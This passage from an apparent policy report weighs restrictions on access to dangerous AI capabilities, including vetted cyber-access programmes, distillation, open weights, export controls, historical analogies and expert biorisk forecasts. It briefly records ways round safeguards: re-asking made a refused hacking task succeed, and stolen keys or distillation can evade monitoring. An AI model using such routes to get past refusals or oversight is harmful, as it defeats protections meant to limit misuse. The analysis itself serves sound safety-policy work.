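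Congress has considered putting such powers into law. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major bills, none of which had passed. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on access by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. As Transformer describes them, the bills would mainly determine which models the public can have. Developers would still decide which customers could use a model's most dangerous abilities.

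### Vetted access for security workers

A security tester who is paid to break into a bank's network asks an AI model for much the same help as a thief would, so the developer has to block both or find out who is asking. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

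Vetting allows some users to make harmless requests that safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program turns off certain safeguards for approved security professionals. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Machine Herald (2026) describes three levels of access: a public model with standard restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for the most trusted users. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that organisations approved by the government could also get versions of GPT-5.6 with relaxed safeguards.

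In a hypothetical example, a classifier blocks 10,000 requests in a day, of which 9,900 are harmless. If the people behind 60% of the harmless requests have passed vetting, the developer can allow 5,940 of them, and 3,960 remain blocked. The people still waiting to be vetted are unlikely to be a random sample. A bank's security team can prove what it does more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, yet the volunteer's software may protect more people.

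Wrongly admitting someone can do more harm under these programmes than under ordinary access, because an approved account has fewer safeguards. Anyone who steals the account's key gets the same freedom. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring approved users. OpenAI looks for patterns across an account's conversations, because 50 requests to test different companies' password systems may be strong evidence of misuse even though one such request is weak evidence. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses, and concedes that this is a real disadvantage with customers.

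Neither company's announcements include error rates for vetting. To judge these programmes, an outsider would need to know how many applicants each one refuses, how many of those appeal successfully and how often approved accounts are later found to be involved in attacks.

### How excluded actors regain the capability

A developer can't cut off someone who has stolen a model's weights. The group that got into Mythos Preview only reached the running model over the internet, so Anthropic could still cut the group off.

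A rival developer can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price of $30 per million output tokens, five million answers averaging 2,000 tokens would cost $300,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is $300 per account, which could pass for ordinary business use. The rival still needs its own good starting model and the computing power to train it.

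A limited release makes distillation harder, because 200 known organisations are easier to monitor than a million anonymous customers. Refusals offer less protection, because a copy can still learn general programming skills from the answers that aren't refused, and those skills also make it better at hacking. If the developer of the copy then publishes its weights, users get those skills without the original developer's monitoring. Experts disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, as the dispute over Kimi K3 showed.

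Publishing a model's weights has the most lasting effect. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are published, although export controls can still work elsewhere in the chain. A model's refusals are a poor substitute for that control. The Decoder reports that when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, testers got it to comply just by asking again.

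Export law was not designed to restrict access to AI models. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, explains that public-domain software is generally exempt from export controls. Officials can inspect chips at a port, but they rarely see someone send a file abroad. The export category that the United States created for model weights in January 2025 covered only closed models.

Governments keep some influence over a model after its publication because of the hardware needed to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte each they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. A rented server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips could hold them, and would cost about $58 an hour at November's price of $7.19 per chip per hour. A criminal group could easily afford that, but it would need an account with a hosting company, which could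 check its identity and watch for signs of an attack. The American rule on remote computing is aimed at large supplies to Chinese companies, so it would not cover a group renting one server.

Identity checks on server rentals would help only against models too large for attackers to run themselves. Schneier cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model was as good as Mythos at finding flaws, although it needed more guidance from the user. Only the developer or its government can restrict access to models like that, and they must do it before the developer publishes the weights.

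## What earlier controls on dangerous technology achieved

Governments restricted dangerous technologies long before AI, so there are decades of outcomes to study. Controls on nuclear exports, dangerous pathogens, cryptography and supercomputers are especially useful cases. They operated under different conditions, and no case matches AI in every respect.

### Nuclear supply controls

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Supplier countries therefore limit exports of the equipment used to make them. If these limits work, states that get outside help should be more likely to build a bomb than similar states that don't.

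Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used yearly records of countries from 1945 to 2000 to test whether "sensitive" assistance helps countries acquire nuclear weapons. He counted three kinds: help with weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building plants that could produce it. Of the twelve countries that received such assistance, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, as did six countries that had received none.

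Kroenig found that assistance made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in any given year, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other differences. Among countries already running a weapons programme, the figure was 4.4. His standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 for the first figure and 1.1 to 17 for the second. The result holds if any one of China, Israel or Pakistan is removed from the data, but is no longer statistically significant if any two are removed.

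Another difficulty is that suppliers choose whom to help. Fuhrmann found that countries give civilian nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A country with a dangerous enemy may attract aid from a supplier that shares that enemy, and it also has a strong reason to want a bomb. In Kroenig's data, 76% of the yearly records for recipients showed a long-running rivalry, compared with 27% for other countries.

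In an example with invented numbers, a country with such a rival has a 20% chance of building a bomb, any other country has a 1% chance, and aid has no effect. With the rivalry rates in Kroenig's data, aid recipients would still be about 2.5 times as likely as non-recipients to build one.

Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help. This narrowed the gap in rivalries to 77% against 74% and raised the estimated effect to about 13 times. But the data do not measure how badly a government wanted the bomb, which a supplier may have known, so he could not match countries on it.

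Scholars disagree more about ordinary civilian nuclear help. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and concluded that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes a weapons programme more likely, especially if the recipient faces a security threat. In a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of Iran, which ran secret plutonium experiments from 1988 to 1992 with material from its Tehran research reactor.

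Kroenig looked at reactors and found the opposite. Countries that had received help building one were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The two results point to different policies, but they don't strictly conflict, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of agreements and also studied which countries started a weapons programme.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Twenty-eight countries had built or started building power reactors by 2009 without ever seeking a bomb. Of the 17 countries that sought one after 1954, only five had already begun an energy programme, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

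Miller's explanation is that civilian trade gives suppliers information and leverage. Intelligence agencies can easily watch reactors and foreign purchases. A country that buys its fuel abroad also has more to lose from sanctions. Thirty-one countries have working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s, the United States wholly or partly blocked enrichment and reprocessing exports to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured tighter safeguards on them. Denying those technologies while supplying ordinary reactors may therefore work better than denying all nuclear technology.

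A state without a nuclear energy programme can be harder to monitor. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier provided a large reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and Miller thinks it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when its programme ended after the 1991 Gulf War.

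### Whether the controls only delayed determined states

Iraq's programme also shows why delay can matter. According to Kroenig, Iraq failed with four methods of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 before settling on a fifth. It spent billions of dollars, and the Gulf War came before it succeeded. More foreign help might have sped up the programme, though Iraq's own management may have caused part of the delay.

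The physicist Scott Kemp argues that the technical barrier has since largely disappeared. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied how countries developed the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. He concluded that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources.

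Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that technology stopped being a real barrier to building a nuclear bomb during the 1970s and 1980s. He still thinks controls can add to the difficulties of a state that manages research badly, such as Libya. Most countries that could build a bomb have not, which he attributes to their economic and security ties and to international norms. A restriction can therefore appear effective because the excluded states had little wish to get around it.

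If nearly every state can build centrifuges alone, as Kemp argues, it is odd that weapons programmes have kept buying parts and designs illegally. Pakistan supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, for example. Buying was presumably faster or more reliable than building, so controls that block such purchases should still delay a programme. Neither Kroenig nor Kemp estimates that delay in years.

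In her book *Market of Doom*, the political scientist Gheorghe argues that controls work when the great powers cooperate to stop suppliers from undercutting one another. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely, or about one every four years. Two did so between 1975 and 1990 (one every eight years), and one between 1991 and 2014 (one in 24 years). Gheorghe contrasts China, India and Israel, which exploited the early competition, with Brazil and Iraq, which met coordinated refusals.

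The pattern fits her theory, but with only ten cases, it could also fit many others. For example, the states that most wanted nuclear weapons may have built them before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

Controls can also push excluded states to manufacture at home, get better at smuggling and turn to less scrupulous suppliers, according to research by Daniel Salisbury described in the Belfer Center's *Why Do Nuclear Policies Backfire?* This is evidence against the response condition, though it does not show that such reactions cancel the controls' whole benefit.

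### The anthrax letters and trusted insiders

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The case tests the identification condition, because the Army had approved Ivins to work with anthrax.

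Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had collected more than 1,000 anthrax samples from laboratories and searched them for four mutations found in the mailed anthrax. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each of them to a flask in Ivins's care. More than 100 people had access to the material, so the Justice Department also relied on other evidence, such as his late nights in the laboratory.

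A National Academies committee reviewed the science in 2011 and found the genetic results consistent with the flask being the source, but less conclusive than the Justice Department had said. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not explored thoroughly. The committee concluded that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case against Ivins.

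If the FBI was right about Ivins, vetting failed badly. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff studied his medical records with a court's permission and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him. Better vetting may be harder than this suggests, because the panel already knew whom the FBI blamed. It also did not examine how many harmless scientists had similar histories, so its findings can't show how many of them a stricter rule would have excluded. If the FBI was wrong, someone else with access to anthrax escaped detection.

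Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that barred certain people from handling the most dangerous pathogens and required FBI checks on anyone else who wanted access. Ivins kept his access for several years under the new rules.

The best study of how these laws affected research is a 2010 paper by Beatrice Dias and three colleagues. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and used an unrestricted bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for comparison. Research on the two restricted pathogens grew overall, and more organisations worked together. But researchers left the field faster than in the comparison group, and each paper took two to five times as much funding as before.

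The rules were probably not the only cause. The government greatly increased funding for defence against biological weapons after 2001, and some of that money went into new laboratories and training, which take years to produce papers. The result still matters for the net balance condition, because the affected scientists were developing vaccines and treatments.

### Cryptography

For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. Companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, but needed special permission for most of those with longer keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try.

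The export controls on encryption did not meet the uplift condition because people abroad had good substitutes. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters later published its source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it into computers.

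In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University catalogued encryption products made outside the United States that could substitute for American ones. They found 805 products from 35 countries, of which at least 167 used strong methods. The count does not show how many people used the products or how well they worked. The controls may have kept ordinary foreign users on weak encryption for years, because many people use whatever comes with their browser, but a spy or criminal who wanted strong encryption could get it.

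The weak keys exposed people who had done nothing wrong. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. By 1997, a graduate student in California could break a 40-bit key in under four hours. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but websites continued to support the old keys. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using them. The controls therefore also did badly when their benefits are weighed against their harms.

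### Supercomputers

American officials also limited exports of powerful computers, which could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. In 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to a civilian buyer in any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. By 2002, the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million, doubling it about every 15 months on average.

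The performance limit above which computers needed an export licence had to keep rising because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a personal computer that the government classified as a weapon. A fixed limit would soon have required licences for office equipment, and officials could not have checked every buyer.

*Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, sets out when limiting exports of powerful computers makes sense. It estimates the power of the best computers that were already too small, cheap and common to control, then looks for military tasks that needed more. A limit can help only if it falls between those two levels of power. That range narrows as ordinary computers improve, and some important military tasks never needed so much power. American scientists had designed much of the country's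 nuclear arsenal on far weaker machines.

Buyers could also link many small computers to do the work of a large one. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2000 that the control system was ineffective because it treated each machine separately. The supercomputer controls show that a rule can meet the effectiveness condition when it begins and fail it a few years later, even without smuggling.

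### How the cases compare with AI

AI chips, published weights and hosted models differ from one another as much as the older technologies do.

| Technology | Physical bottleneck | Ease of copying | Speed of improvement | Value to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Strong | Very hard | Slow | Low |
| Pathogens | Weak once someone has a sample | Easy for a trained person | Slow | High, for vaccines |
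| Encryption software | None | Trivial | Moderate | Very high |
| 1990s supercomputers | Weakened quickly | Hard, but small machines could be linked | Very fast | Moderate |
| AI chips | Strong | Very hard | Very fast | High |
| Published weights | Only the hardware to run them | Trivial | Fast, through new releases | High |
| Hosted models | The developer's servers | Indirect, by training on answers | Very fast | High |

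Like nuclear materials, chips are a physical bottleneck, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a basic bomb stays roughly the same. Much research also needs little hardware. The paper cites an estimate that developers created about half of the new techniques in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

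That makes supercomputers the better guide to how long a chip control lasts. The gap that Goodman and colleagues looked for is wide for training the most advanced models, because no collection of office computers comes close to a modern data centre. It is much narrower for an attacker who only wants to run a model someone else has trained. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because many companies sold processors good enough to build a 1990s supercomputer, whereas a few suppliers control the most advanced chipmaking today.

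Refusing a technology also harms the public more in some cases than in others. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* discusses a plan to enrich uranium commercially with lasers. The risk that it would help spread nuclear weapons was extremely hard to evaluate, but its benefits to consumers were modest at best, since enrichment accounts for at most about 5% of the cost of electricity. A regulator could refuse such a plan without depriving the public of much, whereas refusing a country AI chips affects its hospitals, businesses and cyber defences.

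Published weights are most like encryption software, because nobody can recall the copies. Foreign substitutes matter just as much, since an American ban on publishing weights would not apply to Chinese developers.

One programmer could write the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, but a leading AI model requires an expensive data centre, so governments have far fewer publishers to deal with. Encryption also mainly protects its users, whereas a capable model can be used to plan an attack as well as prevent one. Both differences make the case for controlling model weights stronger than the case for controlling encryption, at least until more groups can afford to train dangerous models.

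Before publication, a weights file is more like a pathogen in a freezer, because one employee could take a copy, which could then be copied any number of times. Background checks on staff would help, but the anthrax case shows the risk of relying on them alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes another approach, used in nuclear power, where the US regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. Inspectors at AI companies could watch staff who had already passed background checks.

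The closest parallel to hosted models is reactor fuel, which a supplier can also monitor and cut off. If Miller is right about nuclear energy, giving a country supervised access could make it easier to restrain than shutting it out. This leverage is weaker for AI because a company that loses a hosted model can download an open one the same day, while a country that loses its fuel supply needs years to build an enrichment plant.

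The vetting of laboratory scientists is a useful comparison for controlling access to the riskiest abilities of hosted AI models. By monitoring use, a developer gets better evidence about approved users than the Army had about its scientists. But the developer has far more people to watch, and it cannot see what they do with the model's answers outside its service.

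## Expert forecasts of how much restrictions would help

Trials, threat reports and historical cases each measure part of a restriction's effect, but none shows how much harm the restriction would prevent, which is what policymakers most want to know. Some researchers have asked experts to estimate this.

### Closed models, DNA screening and epidemics

The most direct attempt to forecast how much restrictions would help is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of large language models (LLMs) and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise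 in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% had a doctorate.

Participants first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. In one scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

The institute then asked how two measures would change the risk. The first would require frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals). Under the second, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

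| Scenario | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both measures in place | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the two measures remove 0.85 points, or about 89% of the increase. Because the institute rounded its figures, the true share could be from about 80% to 100%. If every such epidemic killed 100,000 people, the measures would prevent an average of 850 deaths a year. Deadlier epidemics would raise that number.

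The 0.4% forecast is for both measures together, so it cannot show how much closed models would contribute. The table gives two sets of invented numbers that would both fit the forecast.

| Measures in place | If screening does most of the work | If closed models do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Closed models with safeguards | 1.15% | 0.5% |
| DNA screening | 0.5% | 1.15% |
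| Both | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding closed models to screening would remove only 0.1 points of risk if screening accounts for most of the reduction in risk from the two measures together, but 0.75 points if closed models account for most of it. A government deciding whether to ban open weights would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Combining closed weights with safeguards makes sense, since people can remove safeguards from open models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many safeguards on specialised biological AI tools have not been thoroughly tested. The report also explains why DNA screening might help a lot by itself. Ordering synthetic DNA is probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen, and a company can refuse a suspicious order regardless of which AI model the customer used.

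The forecast also assumes that restrictions would be effective. Participants had to imagine that frontier models were proprietary and weren't asked to estimate whether a government could make them so. If an attacker could download a Chinese open model instead, closing American models would help much less than the forecast implies.

The participants may also have pictured more than the two measures. Governments that required closed weights and DNA screening would probably take other precautions too, such as watching for outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines. If experts gave low forecasts partly because they imagined those precautions, the 89% would overstate what the two measures achieve.

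Righetti also estimated that AI help could raise the risk several times over. His estimate is only partly independent support, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a forecasting survey for his paper.

### What 272 experts said about misuse and accidents

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers accidents as well as misuse. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

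The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030. The worst level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the global collapse of democracy. Each expert gave one set of estimates for business as usual and another for a world in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

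| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities, through misuse or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |

The experts rated misuse as somewhat more dangerous than misalignment, and expected pragmatic efforts to remove a little under half of each risk. But these averages come from different groups, because people rated only the risks they knew about. For weapons and cyberattacks, the 95% interval under business as usual ran from 15.1% to 27.5%.

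We can learn very little about access restrictions from these figures, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the pragmatic efforts vague. The drop from 21% to 12% combines forecasts from experts who had incompatible policies in mind, as their comments show. One imagined limits on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Another, writing about cyberattacks, thought the pragmatic course was "for all sides to have the capability", which is close to the opposite of a restriction.

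The definition of a catastrophe causes a similar problem. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counts, and one expert noted that cyberattacks already cost more than $100 billion over five years. That expert could rate a catastrophe as nearly certain without expecting anyone to die. This is one reason the Delphi figures are so much higher than the forecasts for epidemics, where a yearly risk of 0.3% comes to only 1.5% over five years.

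Saeri and colleagues also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively little responsibility, although chip controls and cloud rules work mainly through such companies.

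These categories describe people's roles in making, using and regulating AI. The experts did not compare American developers with Chinese ones, or vetted users with anonymous ones, so the study provides no evidence on the difference condition. It also does not show where a restriction would work best, because a developer could bear most of the responsibility for a cyberattack even if the cheapest way to prevent it was for a water company to update its software.

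When the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included the concentration of power. Restricting access might reduce the first risk but worsen the second. The net balance condition requires weighing the two against each other, but nobody asked the experts how they would do that.

### Forecasts about chips, open weights and licensing

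Other recent surveys cover the policies more directly but ask different questions about them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) invited forecasts of whether the government would adopt new controls on frontier AI development by 31 July 2026. Even accurate forecasts of adoption would not show whether the controls made anyone safer.

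The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about who will have frontier AI by 2035 and how well governments will manage it. In the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents rated how a major open-source release that matched the best models would affect the spread of AI capabilities and the coherence of AI governance. They did not rate its effect on misuse or accidents. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* that the experts disagreed on almost everything except that governance is failing, which most of them believed.

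The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, how likely AI was to cause catastrophes and smaller disasters, and how large losses from cybercrime would be. It could link restrictions to harm by asking what losses people expect if a government restricts releases and if none does. The difference would at least show what people expect such a policy to achieve, though, as with the epidemic forecasts, they might imagine other policies changing too.

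### How accurate the forecasters have been

The participants in the 2025 epidemic study underestimated AI progress. Most did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

Later that year, forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, before the results were published.

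| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists knew the most about the work but forecast least accurately, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the gap between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

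The experts expected AI to pass tests later than it did, which makes the danger look too distant. They also assumed too readily that AI would make novices competent in a laboratory, which makes the danger look too great. There is no reason to think these errors cancel out. The trial used models from mid-2025, so the second error may be shrinking as models improve.

People barely changed their forecasts of an epidemic after either discovery. The median expert in the 2025 study put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI matched them before then, yet the median forecast for 2028 in the survey by Parry and colleagues was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and the second used a slightly broader definition that counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Even so, if experts don't raise their estimates when a condition they said would increase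 the risk is met, their forecasts of what would happen under a restriction may be just as unreliable.

Learning the trial's results then lowered the median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The small change could be reasonable, since novices in a laboratory are only one part of the risk.

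The forecasters expected the risk of an outbreak to rise with the uplift AI gives novices. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% in the earlier study's influenza scenario. Closed models and screening might therefore remove 0.85 percentage points of risk only if AI were far more useful to novices than the models in the trial. With a fivefold uplift, as in the first case, AI would add only about 0.4 points, so the measures could remove at most that much.

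### Why agreement is not enough

Averaging many opinions cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that people share. All three groups in Parry and colleagues' survey overestimated how much AI would help, so adding more of the same kinds of people would not have fixed the forecast. If any two experts' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of 272 experts would still have a typical error 71% as large as one expert's. The Delphi study's interval of 15.1% to 27.5% shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but it does not account for errors they share.

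The way experts are chosen can skew their forecasts in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* found that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower chances of a biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did. The organisers had recruited some of those experts for their work on catastrophic risks.

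Agreement can also come from people reading one another's answers. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably after participants saw the results and one another's forecasts. Participants changed their forecasts partly because of the evidence, but some may also have moved towards the group, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

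Waiting for outcomes would not soon show which forecast is more accurate. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 88% if the yearly risk is 1.25% and 96% if it is 0.4%, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the lower forecast. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic before that record was twenty times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.4% as at 1.25%.

Researchers can get answers much sooner by asking about more common events. They could have forecasters predict how many novices would finish a laboratory task with a closed model, with the best open model and with the internet alone, and then run the trial. The results would show how accurate the forecasts were and how much uplift the closed model gave. Parry and colleagues have already collected predictions for a repeat of the original trial. The median forecaster now expects 7% of novices with AI to finish the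 core tasks in a repeat with models from 2026, and 11% with models from 2030.
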